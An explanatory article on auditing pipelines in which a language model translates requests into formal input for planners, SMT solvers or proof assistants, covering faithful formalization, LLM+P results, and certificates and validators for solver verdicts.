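# Auditing pipelines that pair a language model with a deterministic solver

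## What is a language model and solver pipeline, and what does auditing it mean?

A language model and solver pipeline answers questions using two kinds of program. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, translates the user's request into a formal notation. A solver, which is a program that applies fixed rules to formally stated problems, then works out the result, and the model usually puts that result back into ordinary language. The pipeline uses a solver because language models handle everyday wording well but make mistakes in long deductions. Solvers deduce reliably, but they need the model's translation because they cannot read English. Auditing such a pipeline means determining which program performed each step and whether the notation given to the solver correctly stated the user's problem.

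Suppose a user needs two hours with a colleague, Ana. The meeting cannot start before 9:00, it has to end by 12:00, and Ana is busy from 10:00 to 11:00. Is there a slot? The model writes *s* for the starting hour and turns the request into three lines:

```
s ≥ 9
s + 2 ≤ 12
s + 2 ≤ 10  or  s ≥ 11
```

The solver receives only these lines. The first two allow only starting times from 9 to 10, but the third requires a start at 8 or earlier or at 11 or later, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The model then reports to the user that no two-hour slot fits.

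The three lines are the formal input, and the step where the model writes them is formalization (some papers call it autoformalization or extraction). "Unsatisfiable" is the verdict, and the sentence the user reads is the report. The formal input here is faithful, meaning that it states the user's problem with nothing relevant added, dropped or changed. If the model had left out the third line, the solver would have returned "satisfiable" with 9:00 as the time, and the user would have booked a meeting that Ana has to leave halfway through. A mistake like this, which the solver processes without an error message, is a silent error.

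### What solvers guarantee and what they read

People can trust a solver because of properties they can prove about its algorithm. A solver is sound if whatever it returns is correct for its input. For a solver that looks for values, this means that any assignment it produces satisfies the formula (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *SatLM*). A solver is complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies both terms to planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Most classical planners produce logically correct plans and will output a plan if there is one.

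Deterministic means that the same input always gives the same output. Determinism alone does not separate a solver from a model, because Liu and colleagues also describe GPT-4's responses as deterministic when they set its temperature (the setting that controls randomness in its choice of words) to 0. Unlike a solver, a model at that setting is not sound, so it can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

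Even a complete solver can take a long time to finish, so real systems set time limits. Liu and colleagues gave their planner 200 seconds per problem. Ye and colleagues list several outcomes besides an answer. The solver may reject badly formed input, run out of time, or find the constraints contradictory, as with x = y + 1 and y = x + 1. Their system also flags constraints that are too loose to fix one answer, as with x = y + 1 and x > 0. A timeout is not evidence that no solution exists, so reporting a timeout as "impossible" is wrong even though the solver made no mistake.

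Solvers differ mainly in the notation they accept.

| Kind of solver | Formal input | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, such as Fast Downward | PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language): a domain file with the possible actions, a problem file with the objects, starting facts and goal | A plan, or none |
| SMT solver, such as Z3 | Logical formulas, which may include arithmetic | Satisfiable, with values, or unsatisfiable |
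| Constraint solver, such as python-constraint | Variables, the values each may take, and constraints among them | Values that meet every constraint, or none |
| First-order theorem prover, such as Prover9 | Premises and a conclusion in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" | Conclusion true, false or undetermined |
| Rules engine, such as Pyke | Facts, if-then rules and a query, in the style of the language Prolog | Whether the query follows |
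| Answer set solver | Facts and rules, with background knowledge | Sets of facts that fit all the rules |
| Proof assistant, such as Lean | A theorem and a proof, both in the assistant's own language | Proof accepted or rejected |

Lean differs from the others on this list because in many systems the model writes both the theorem and the proof, and Lean only checks the proof. The list is also incomplete. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) describes pipelines that send travel and scheduling problems to planners, SMT solvers and integer programming solvers, which optimize a quantity under linear constraints.

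### The early systems

Most of the founding papers appeared within about a year. *PAL* (Luyu Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced program-aided prompting, in which the model writes a program and an interpreter, such as Python's, runs it. In *LLM+P*, the model writes a PDDL problem file and a classical planner finds the plan. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) connects a model to four solvers (Pyke, Prover9, python-constraint and Z3), each with its own notation and type of problem. *SatLM* turns every task into constraints for a single solver, Z3 in its implementation. In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the model translates the premises and conclusion into first-order logic ten times, Prover9 checks each translation, and the majority verdict becomes the answer.

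These systems give the solver different amounts of work. Ye and colleagues divide answering a question into parsing the text, planning the steps of a solution, and executing them. In program-aided prompting, the model parses and plans, because the program it writes fixes the order of the calculation, and the interpreter only executes it. In SatLM, the model only parses, and the solver plans and executes. On GSM-Sys, a set of school arithmetic problems that require systems of equations, SatLM answered 69.4% correctly and program-aided prompting 43.4%, both with OpenAI's Codex model. On the wider GSM collection, where the wording often suggests the order of the steps, SatLM scored 71.8% and program-aided prompting 72.7%. An auditor who finds an interpreter in the pipeline therefore knows that the execution was mechanical, but not yet whether the model planned the solution.

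*LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) makes a similar distinction within planning, between models that propose actions and models that only write the description a planner works from. It surveys about 80 papers on the second kind.

### The three steps and their conditions

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, reduce such pipelines to one chain:

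q → φ → v → a

The language model translates a query *q* into a formula φ, the solver computes a verdict *v* from φ, and the model writes an answer *a* that reports *v*. These steps are called formalization, decision and narration. Formalization and narration are random in principle because the model samples its words. Decision is a fixed procedure *D*, which can attach a certificate to the verdict. A certificate is evidence that a separate, simpler program can check.

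Huang and Deng's model covers yes-or-no questions with the verdicts "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". It also needs a rule, ρ, that converts a verdict into an answer. For Ana's meeting, ρ turns "unsatisfiable" into "no, there is no slot". The answer that a verdict gives depends on how the language model posed the problem. In Huang and Deng's own setting, the solver looks for a counterexample to a property, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

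Write φ⋆ for the formula that the user's request called for, and e(a) for the conclusion that the answer states. Huang and Deng then set one condition for each step:

- D(φ) = D(φ⋆): the formula has the verdict that the intended formula would have had.
- v = D(φ): the verdict passed on is the one that the solver's procedure gives for this formula.
- e(a) = ρ(v): the conclusion in the report matches the verdict.

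If all three hold, substitution gives e(a) = ρ(v) = ρ(D(φ)) = ρ(D(φ⋆)). The last term is the true answer, provided that the solver is sound and complete and that φ⋆ and ρ express the question. But a correct answer does not imply that all three hold. When there are only two possible verdicts, a formula that yields the wrong verdict and a report that misstates that verdict together give the user the right answer, so scoring final answers will not reveal either error.

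Olausson and colleagues describe a case in which only the condition on the formula fails. The premises state that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read "Walden". The model's formulas never stated that Harry is a person, so Prover9 correctly found that they did not settle whether Harry gains knowledge and returned "Uncertain", which is the wrong answer to the question.

Huang and Deng's condition on the formula compares only verdicts, so a wrong formula can satisfy it. Suppose the model had written 11 instead of 12 in Ana's second line. The constraints would still have been unsatisfiable, so the verdict would have matched by luck. The mistake would affect the verdict only if something else changed. For example, if Ana's appointment moved to 9:00–10:00, the correct lines would allow a start at 10:00, but the wrong ones would allow no start at all. Faithful formal input,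 in the sense used for the meeting above, is therefore a stricter standard than Huang and Deng's condition, and an auditor who cares about the next request as well as this one needs it.

A pipeline can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) asked crowd-workers to inspect the formal reasoning behind answers already known to be correct. The workers found the reasoning fully correct more than 90% of the time for arithmetic, planning by a kitchen robot and sports questions, but only 66.7% of the time for StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Some of their objections were mistaken, though few of those about StrategyQA were. In one example, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but relied on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan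 and India. Lyu and colleagues attribute the StrategyQA result to the true-or-false format, in which bad reasoning can easily produce the right answer. That is plausible but cannot be the full explanation, since the sports questions also have two possible answers.

### Faithful by construction

Lyu and colleagues wanted explanation more than accuracy. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the answer need not follow from that reasoning. They reproduce an arithmetic example whose final answer, 0, appears nowhere in the reasoning. In their system, the model writes its reasoning as a commented program in Python, PDDL or the rule language Datalog, and a solver runs the program to get the answer. Such a pipeline is faithful by construction, because the written reasoning explains the answer by producing it when run.

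Lyu and colleagues use "faithful" in a different sense from "faithful formal input". They call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, rather than merely convincing people. A program that misrepresents the request gives a wrong answer but is still a faithful explanation of that answer. They note that their method exposes the reasoning behind both right and wrong answers.

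The claim holds for less of the pipeline than its name suggests. Only the code runs, but a user without programming experience can read only the comments beside it. In the main experiments, nothing ensured that the comments matched the code, so a reviewer who reads only the comments may be reading about a different calculation.

The code can also contain very little of the reasoning that matters. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model wrote down the densities of pears and water from its own knowledge, and the Datalog program then compared the two numbers. The comparison is fully explained, but there is no explanation for the densities, which determine the answer.

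Most importantly, the guarantee starts only once the program exists. Lyu and colleagues concede that the translation step "is still opaque". Reading the program shows that the deadline was 12, but not why the model wrote 12. Nor does it show whether the model read the request carefully or chose an answer first and wrote code to produce it, because the code would run identically in either case.

### The auditor's two questions

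Auditing includes checking which component performed each step, because formulas in a log do not prove that a solver decided anything. Olausson and colleagues tested a variant in which the model wrote the formulas and then judged them itself, without Prover9. Its log could look much the same as the full pipeline's up to the last line. With StarCoder+, a small open model, this variant did no better on the FOLIO logic problems than always giving the most common answer, while the full pipeline reached 56.0%.

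Even a solver that runs may contribute little. When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and had the model work out the answer itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 points on school arithmetic but rose by 2.9 on kitchen-robot tasks. They suggest that the robot tasks were easy because they involved only three kinds of action, and each action in the plan corresponded directly to a step the model had already written. These figures come from a Codex model that OpenAI withdrew in 2023, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect today. Whatever the model, it is worth checking how much the solver contributes, because this can differ greatly between pipelines with the same diagram.

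Auditing includes checking whether the formal input faithfully represents the request. A better solver does not help with this, because the solver never sees the request. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes this problem, noting that an interpreter will run a wrong program exactly as written and that translation errors go unchecked. Extra care does not fully solve it. *HyperLogic* (2026) presents a set of Chinese logic problems whose reference answers come from running code. Two models translated each problem independently, and the process included several rounds of auditing and expert review. The paper still warns that both translations may share a misreading, in which case the two results agree but are wrong.

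## How does LLM+P divide the work between model and planner?

In LLM+P, a language model writes one file, a planner reads it together with a second file that a person wrote, and the model rewords the planner's plan. Liu and colleagues see the model's task as translation, with PDDL as one more language. They reason that a model that translates well between human languages should be able to rewrite a planning problem in PDDL, even if it plans badly.

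### Who supplies what

A classical planning problem has five parts:

P = ⟨S, s₀, G, A, f⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in, s₀ is the starting state, G is the set of goal states and A is the set of actions. The function f maps a state and an action to the next state. A plan starting in s₀ is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state where the action is taken and all the goal conditions hold at the end.

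In LLM+P, a human expert writes the PDDL domain file, which fixes A and f for every problem of one type. It also names the predicates, which are the properties and relations that a problem file can use, such as "on" or "clear". The model writes the PDDL problem file, which names the objects and fixes s₀ and G.

| Part of the work | Who or what supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Domain file | A human expert | Once per domain |
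| Worked example: a simple problem in English with its problem file | People, in advance | Once per domain |
| Decision to use the pipeline | Something outside LLM+P | Every request |
| Problem file | The model | Every request |
| Search for a plan | The planner, Fast Downward | Every request |
| Plan in ordinary language | The model | Every request, unless a robot executes the plan directly |

For the third row, Liu and colleagues assume that the robot can determine from its conversation with the user when to call LLM+P, and they leave automatic recognition to future work. A deployed product needs a way to make this decision. If it wrongly bypasses the pipeline, the model answers alone and leaves no formal input to audit.

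This division limits the mistakes the model can make. The model cannot change what an action does, because the expert has already defined that, but it can still misstate which objects exist, where they are and what the user wants.

The model can also misstate costs. In a demonstration with a real robot, the user asked it to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away a soup can from the side table. The model copied the distances between these places into the problem file and added an instruction to minimize the total cost. The planner's route, with a cost of 22, took the bottle along to the side table and dealt with the can on the way. GPT-4's own plan delivered the bottle first and went back for the can, at a cost of 31. The planner's route is optimal for the distances in the file, so if the model had copied one of them wrongly, the route might not have been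 the best one for the actual house.

### The five-block problem

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with problem P1. Five blocks stand in one tower. From the table up, they are b1, b2, b4, b3 and b5. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b4 on b1, and b3 on b5. Only one block can rest directly on another, and the robot's arm starts empty.

GPT-4, when asked for a plan directly, proposed six moves. The table compares them with the plan that Fast Downward later found.

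| Move | GPT-4's own plan | Fast Downward's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b5 to the table | Unstack b5, put it down |
| 2 | b3 onto b5 | Unstack b3, stack it on b5 |
| 3 | b4 to the table | Unstack b4, put it down |
| 4 | b2 onto b5 | Unstack b2, put it down |
| 5 | b1 onto b2 | Pick up b1, stack it on b2 |
| 6 | b4 onto b1 | Pick up b4, stack it on b1 |

GPT-4's fourth move is illegal because b3 has been on b5 since the second move. The other five moves match the planner's, and the plan would have worked if the fourth had put b2 on the table. Liu and colleagues found such errors throughout GPT-4's direct plans. The model did not track preconditions, such as whether a block was still clear. In the bartending domain, it reused shot glasses without cleaning them.

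They then asked GPT-4 for a problem file instead of a plan, at first without a worked example. A faithful file for P1 looks like this:

```
(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
(:init (on-table b1) (on b2 b1) (on b4 b2)
       (on b3 b4) (on b5 b3) (clear b5) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b4 b1) (on b3 b5)))
```

GPT-4 got the blocks, the four "on" facts and the goal right, but it wrote `(empty)` where the domain has `(arm-empty)` and left out `(on-table b1)`. Under the usual rules of this domain, either mistake alone would prevent a plan. The arm has to be empty before it can lift anything, so without `(arm-empty)` there is no possible first action. The arm can pick up a block from the table only if the file lists that block as on the table, so it could never move b1 onto b2.

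The two mistakes have different causes. The domain file calls the condition "arm-empty", but that name is not in P1's English text and the prompt did not include the domain file, so GPT-4 had to guess it. The fact that b1 is on the table is in the text, but GPT-4 omitted it. Neither mistake would mislead a user, because the planner would return no plan. But a file with two blocks swapped in the goal could easily yield a valid plan for the wrong tower.

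The worked example was another five-block tower with its problem file, which contained both `on-table` and `arm-empty`. With this example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a solvable file, and Fast Downward returned the twelve actions in the table's right-hand column. There are twelve because the domain treats lifting and placing a block as separate actions.

No shorter plan exists. All five blocks have to move, and b4 has to move twice. It must end up on b1, but b1 stays covered until b2 moves, and b2 cannot move until b4 is off it. That makes at least six moves, or twelve actions.

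### The 2023 results

Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P on seven domains from past International Planning Competitions, with 20 automatically generated tasks in each. They used GPT-4 as it was in September 2023 and limited the planner to 200 seconds. For comparison, they had GPT-4 plan directly, with and without an example. They also tried Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes next actions and rates the partial plans. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

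| Domain | GPT-4, no example | GPT-4, with example | Tree of Thoughts | LLM+P, no example | LLM+P, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 (100) |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 20 | 15 (30) | 0 (5) | 0 | 90 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 25 (60) | 35 (50) | 10 (20) | 0 | 95 (100) |
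| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 0 | 0 (25) | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Termes (building towers) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld (changing tires) | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 10 (90) |

The figures outside brackets count optimal plans. In the GPT-4 and Tree of Thoughts columns, the bracketed figures count all correct plans, including ones that are longer than necessary. In the last column, which covers the pipeline, they instead give the success rate with a second planner setting, LAMA, which does not guarantee the shortest plan. Liu and colleagues report this rate for domains where the optimal search ran out of time.

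In Barman, the optimal search solved 4 of 20 tasks, while LAMA solved all 20 from the same kind of file. The other 16 had failed because the search was too slow, not because of the translation. Across all seven domains, LLM+P found optimal plans for 64 of 140 tasks, and it solved 97 when LAMA's plans are also counted. GPT-4 with an example produced 24 correct plans. The 64 optimal plans cover 46% of the tasks, although Liu and colleagues write that LLM+P found an optimal plan for the majority of problems.

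The column of zeros shows how much LLM+P depends on its worked example. GPT-4 may still have understood the problems, since P1 suggests that much of its difficulty was not knowing the domain's vocabulary.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to mis-specified problem files. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the robots could not cross the floor and the problem had no solution. This is consistent with the table, where 33 of the 76 tasks without an optimal plan succeeded under LAMA, leaving 43 that faulty files could explain.

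### What counted as a success

The dataset includes a reference problem file for every task, so a strict test could have run each plan on the reference problem and checked whether it reached the goal. The LLM+P paper describes no such test for the pipeline's plans. It describes giving GPT-4's problem file to Fast Downward and recording the success rate, whereas people checked the plans GPT-4 wrote directly by hand. Based on that description, a success means that the planner found a plan for whatever problem GPT-4 wrote.

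The 97 successes are therefore an upper limit on the number of correct plans. If *w* of them came from files that misstated the task and led to plans that fail on the real one, the true success rate is (97 − *w*)/140. The paper does not report *w*. The comparison with GPT-4 may also favor the pipeline, because the hand check of GPT-4's direct plans would have caught any that solved the wrong problem.

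Because of the same gap, the finding about failures is not evidence that silent errors were rare. If a task counts as failed only when the planner returns nothing, most failures will come from unsolvable files, and files with silent errors will be counted as successes.

Two research groups have since rerun LLM+P with newer models. *DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o on eight competition domains and counted a run as successful only if the plan was verified to be executable and to reach the goal. LLM+P's success rate averaged 71.9%, but it was 15% on Floortile and 5% on Visitall, a grid-covering domain. *DUPLEX* does not specify whether plans were checked against the reference problem or the generated one. Checking them against the generated problem would mostly have repeated the planner's own work.

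*LAPI(S)2* (Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, 2026) reran the original seven domains with Claude Sonnet 4.6. LLM+P reached 99% with examples and 71% without. On Floortile, where GPT-4 had failed every task, it reached 100% with examples. These figures measure self-consistency, which is whether the plan is valid for the files the pipeline used. Models have therefore become much better at writing solvable problem files, though not necessarily faithful ones. The worked example still matters, since LLM+P scored 95% on Barman with examples and 0% without.

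### How later systems moved the boundary

In later systems, the model writes anything from part of the problem file to all of the PDDL. Kagitha, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation*, sort earlier work by what the model writes: only the goal, the problem file (as in LLM+P), the preconditions and effects of actions, the whole domain file, or both files.

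DUPLEX gives the model less to do than LLM+P does. The model only extracts objects, relations and states from the text into a structured list. An ordinary script then turns the list into PDDL, which rules out syntax errors such as missing parentheses. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, DUPLEX averaged 83.8% on the eight competition domains, compared with 71.9% for LLM+P with the much larger GPT-4o.

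The script cannot supply facts that the model omits. On household tasks, whose descriptions leave out many details, the small model averaged only 50.9%. LLM+P scored 20.0% on these tasks, below the 27.2% that GPT-4o scored when planning directly.

When the planner fails, DUPLEX passes the error message to GPT-4o, which revises the problem file until the planner finds a plan. This raised the household average to 83.5%. A revision may add facts that the text omits. Hua and colleagues give the example of a running microwave, whose door must be closed. Adding such a fact is reasonable, but the loop stops once a plan exists, and a false fact can also make a problem solvable. Musumeci and colleagues instruct the model not to change the starting state during repairs, to keep it from replacing the user's problem with an easier one. An auditor of a system with a repair loop needs every version of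 the file, because the last one may contain facts that neither the user nor the first translation supplied.

Other systems have the model write the domain file too. *NL2Plan* (2024) builds both files step by step from a short text, and the user only has to describe the problem and act on the plan. It validates its work, but after a fixed number of attempts it moves on to the next step even if the code is still invalid. *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning* (2024) describes a system that tests its files in the environment and uses the results to refine the domain file. Across ten environments, it solved 66% of tasks on average, compared with 29% for GPT-4 planning by itself.

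When the model writes the domain file, it also defines what the actions do. If it left out the rule that a block must be clear before the arm can stack another on it, a planner using that file would accept GPT-4's illegal fourth move in P1. The plan would then fail on a real table even though it was valid under the domain file.

Musumeci and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their system writes its own domain files, and all of its plans for the seven domains were valid under those files. Only 73% of the plans worked in a simulator based on the reference domains. The rate was 90% for Blocksworld, 45% for Tyreworld and 35% for Storage. Some failures may have come from the test itself, because a language model matched the names in the generated files to those in the simulator.

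Musumeci and colleagues also report that no plan from LLM+P, or from three frontier models planning directly, ran in the simulator. That is hard to believe, because LLM+P used the reference domain files and at least some of its plans should have worked. The paper does not explain why none did. The 73% reported for their own system is more informative than the comparison.

A different approach uses the model only while engineers are building the planner. *Planning in the LLM Era*, a 2026 position paper by Katz, Kokel and colleagues, recommends having the model write a PDDL domain or program code that people can test once and then run many times without calling the model again. In one version, the model writes the functions that generate successor states and recognize the goal, and a standard search algorithm uses them to search for a plan. In another, the model writes a policy, a program that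 produces the actions for a whole family of problems.

A policy runs mechanically, but the model devises the strategy beforehand, as in program-aided prompting. Katz and colleagues mention domains in which models produced incorrect strategies. They also criticize current systems that write PDDL, because these accept any revision that is valid and solvable without comparing it with the version it replaces.

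### Can the model plan without the planner?

The case for LLM+P rested on GPT-4's poor planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested whether newer models still need an external planner. They generated 360 new tasks in eight competition domains, gave each model the PDDL files and one attempt, and allowed no tools. The planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task. VAL, an independent plan validator, checked every result.

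| Planner or model | Tasks solved, of 360 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the last column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the files with a random string. This doesn't affect a planner, but it removes hints such as "truck" or "drive" that a model could use. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. Its reasoning showed that it often recognized familiar domains from their structure, so memory may have helped. But it never recognized four of the eight domains, and it solved only seven fewer tasks across those four.

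The tasks were also far larger than P1, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and some of the models' valid plans were several hundred steps long.

The results varied widely by domain. In Spanner, a domain about collecting tools and tightening nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles, the model solved 16 and the planner 31. The experiment accepted plans of any length. Corrêa and colleagues say that planners keep a decisive advantage when the task requires a shortest plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the towers, which on P1 would take seven moves instead of six. Planners also use much less computing power, since they run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds.

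Because the models received PDDL, this experiment doesn't show how well they translate requests. But PDDL input is the relevant case for an auditor, because a model that has just written a good problem file could go on to write the plan itself, and that plan might be as valid as a planner's.

Direct comparisons between pipelines and unaided models now give mixed results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four datasets from PlanBench, a widely used set of planning problems. With a PDDL pipeline, GPT-5.4 solved every task in three datasets and over 90% in the fourth, much better than it did alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline.

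Kagitha and colleagues compared direct planning with writing PDDL, using four open models in two domains, and validated the plans against reference files. When the models wrote the PDDL in a single pass, neither approach was clearly better across the eight comparisons. When the pipeline included an additional step, such as revising the PDDL, its best version did better than direct planning in all eight.

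These results change how much a valid plan reveals about its origin. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

P(valid plan | the planner ran) / P(valid plan | the model planned alone)

In the 2023 results for Tyreworld, LLM+P solved 90% of tasks with LAMA and GPT-4 alone solved 15%, a ratio of 6, so a valid plan was fairly good evidence that a planner had produced it. The evidence was stronger in Barman, where GPT-4 alone solved nothing. For Gemini 3 Flash on PlanBench, the ratio is about 1, so a valid plan is not evidence of its source. In Spanner, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30, a ratio of about 0.67, so a valid plan is weak evidence that the model did the planning. With models this capable, an auditor cannot infer from a plan's quality that the planner ran, and needs a record of the run.

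## What does the solver's answer guarantee, and does the guarantee reach the user?

A solver's verdict is guaranteed to be correct if the formal input faithfully represents the user's question and the solver is sound. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

Suppose a user says that a key is in the drawer or in the coat and that it is not in the drawer, and then asks whether it is in the coat. Write *x* for "the key is in the drawer" and *y* for "the key is in the coat". A common way to test whether a conclusion follows is to add its opposite to the facts and ask the solver whether everything can be true together:

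(x or y) and not x and not y

The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the key must be in the coat. Huang and Deng's rule ρ, which converts verdicts into answers, gives "yes".

Suppose the user had said "the drawer, the coat or the car", and the model left out the car. The solver would receive the same formula and return the same verdict, which would still be correct for that formula, but "yes" would be the wrong answer. The faithful formula, with *z* for the car, is (x or y or z) and not x and not y, which is satisfiable because the key may be in the car.

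### Certificates for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable"

The condition on the solver can fail too, because a program may contain bugs even if its algorithm is provably sound. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports wrong "unsatisfiable" verdicts from Z3 and from clasp, an answer set solver. A certificate lets an auditor check a single verdict without trusting the solver that produced it.

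A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check because the solver also returns values for the variables. For the formula with the car, the values are x false, y false and z true. A checker substitutes them into the formula and needs only one pass to confirm that every clause, a group of statements joined by "or", is true. The clause "x or y or z" is true because z is, and "not x" and "not y" are true because x and y are false.

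"Unsatisfiable" comes with no values to substitute. For the formula without the car, an auditor can try all four possibilities:

| x | y | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | x or y |
| true | false | not x |
| false | true | not y |
| true | true | not x, and also not y |

Huang and Deng checked their "unsatisfiable" verdicts with truth tables, but their formulas had only 8 or 10 variables, so each table had at most 1,024 rows. Each extra variable doubles the number of rows, so a formula with 50 variables would need more than 10¹⁵.

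For larger formulas, a solver can write a refutation proof. In the LRAT format, which Philipp describes, the proof is a list of clauses that each follow from earlier ones by a simple check. It ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Every step names the clauses that justify it. The formula about the key needs one step:

```
1.  x or y          given
2.  not x           given
3.  not y           given
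4.  empty clause    from 2, 3, 1
```

Clause 2 makes x false and clause 3 makes y false, so nothing in clause 1 can be true. The checker follows the references in order and never has to search, which keeps it small.

Most refutations need intermediate steps. Philipp's example has the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". No clause fixes a variable by itself, so the proof first derives x. If x were false, the first clause would require y to be true and the second would require y to be false, so x must be true. The third clause then requires y to be true and the fourth requires y to be false, so the clauses cannot all hold.

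Arithmetic needs one more kind of step, in which the checker adds up inequalities. In the scheduling example from the first section, Ana's appointment required a start time s with s + 2 ≤ 10 or s ≥ 11. Adding s + 2 ≤ 10 and s ≥ 9 gives 11 ≤ 10, and adding s ≥ 11 and s + 2 ≤ 12 gives 13 ≤ 12, so both options are impossible. Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates that list the number to multiply each inequality by before adding, which is always 1 in this example.

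Proof checkers can be wrong too. Philipp found defects in three of them, including drat-trim, and a solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one it had received. An auditor should therefore give the checker the stored formal input, not the solver's restatement. Philipp's own checkers have machine-checked soundness proofs. But AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no person reviewed them, so confidence in the checkers rests on the tools that verified them and on human review of the specifications.

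### Plans and their validators

A plan needs no separate certificate of validity, because a program can check the plan by stepping through it. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, explain that their validator, VAL, became possible once a planning competition had defined what its language meant, and therefore what counted as a valid plan.

A validator keeps a list of the facts that are currently true, beginning with those in the problem file. For each action, it checks the preconditions against the list, removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those it makes true. After the last action, it checks the goal against the list. In the five-block problem from the previous section, placing b3 on b5 removes "b5 is clear" from the list. GPT-4's fourth move put b2 on b5, which requires b5 to be clear, so a validator would stop there.

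VAL itself has accepted wrong plans. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that it could confuse different facts. If an action required `(P OA OB)`, VAL accepted `(P O AOB)` instead, apparently because the object names are identical when joined. VAL also crashed on 111 competition problems, although the wrong acceptances did not occur in those problems.

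Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs and built a new validator in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. They proved that the validator accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under their definition of PDDL. Their definition of a valid plan is 50 lines long, compared with 224 in VAL, so it is easier for a person to check. The proof does not cover the parser that reads the files.

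Stepping through a plan cannot show that no cheaper plan exists. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), Dold, Helmert and colleagues propose a certificate for this. Take the robot's tidying route in LLM+P, which had a cost of 22. The certificate would describe a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and a cost, and a checker would confirm that:

- the set contains the starting state at cost 0;
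- no action leads from a pair in the set to a pair outside it;
- no pair in the set combines a goal state with a cost below 22.

The robot can never leave the set, so it cannot reach the goal for less than 22. Similar reasoning can prove that a problem has no plan at all.

Such certificates are much less established than refutation proofs. Competitions for satisfiability solvers already require proofs of "unsatisfiable" answers, but Dold and colleagues describe work on certifying optimal plans as still at an early stage. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) points out that certificates of optimality or unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case. An auditor of a planning pipeline can therefore check any plan the planner returns, but may have to trust the planner when it finds none.

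### Proofs checked by a kernel

In Lean, the proof is the certificate. The formula about the key becomes a theorem stating that its three parts cannot all be true:

```
example (x y : Prop) : ¬((x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y) :=
  fun ⟨h, hx, hy⟩ => h.elim hx hy
```

The first line states the theorem and the second proves it. `h` stands for "x or y", `hx` for "not x" and `hy` for "not y". The proof has two cases, because `h` is true if either x or y is true. If x is true, that contradicts `hx`, and if y is true, that contradicts `hy`.

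Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every inference in a proof, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Abdulaziz and Lammich describe the same design in Isabelle, where a bug in the tools around the kernel can cause it to reject a proof but cannot make it accept a false theorem.

An auditor still has to look for gaps the author left on purpose. Lean and Isabelle both let an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and add axioms without proving them. The auditor also has to read the theorem, because the kernel would accept this proof even if the user had mentioned the car.

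### What determinism does and does not give

Because a solver is deterministic, an auditor can run the stored formal input again and compare the verdicts. If they match, the record is probably genuine. The verdict may still be wrong, because a solver with a bug will usually repeat its mistake, so the auditor needs a certificate to test the verdict itself.

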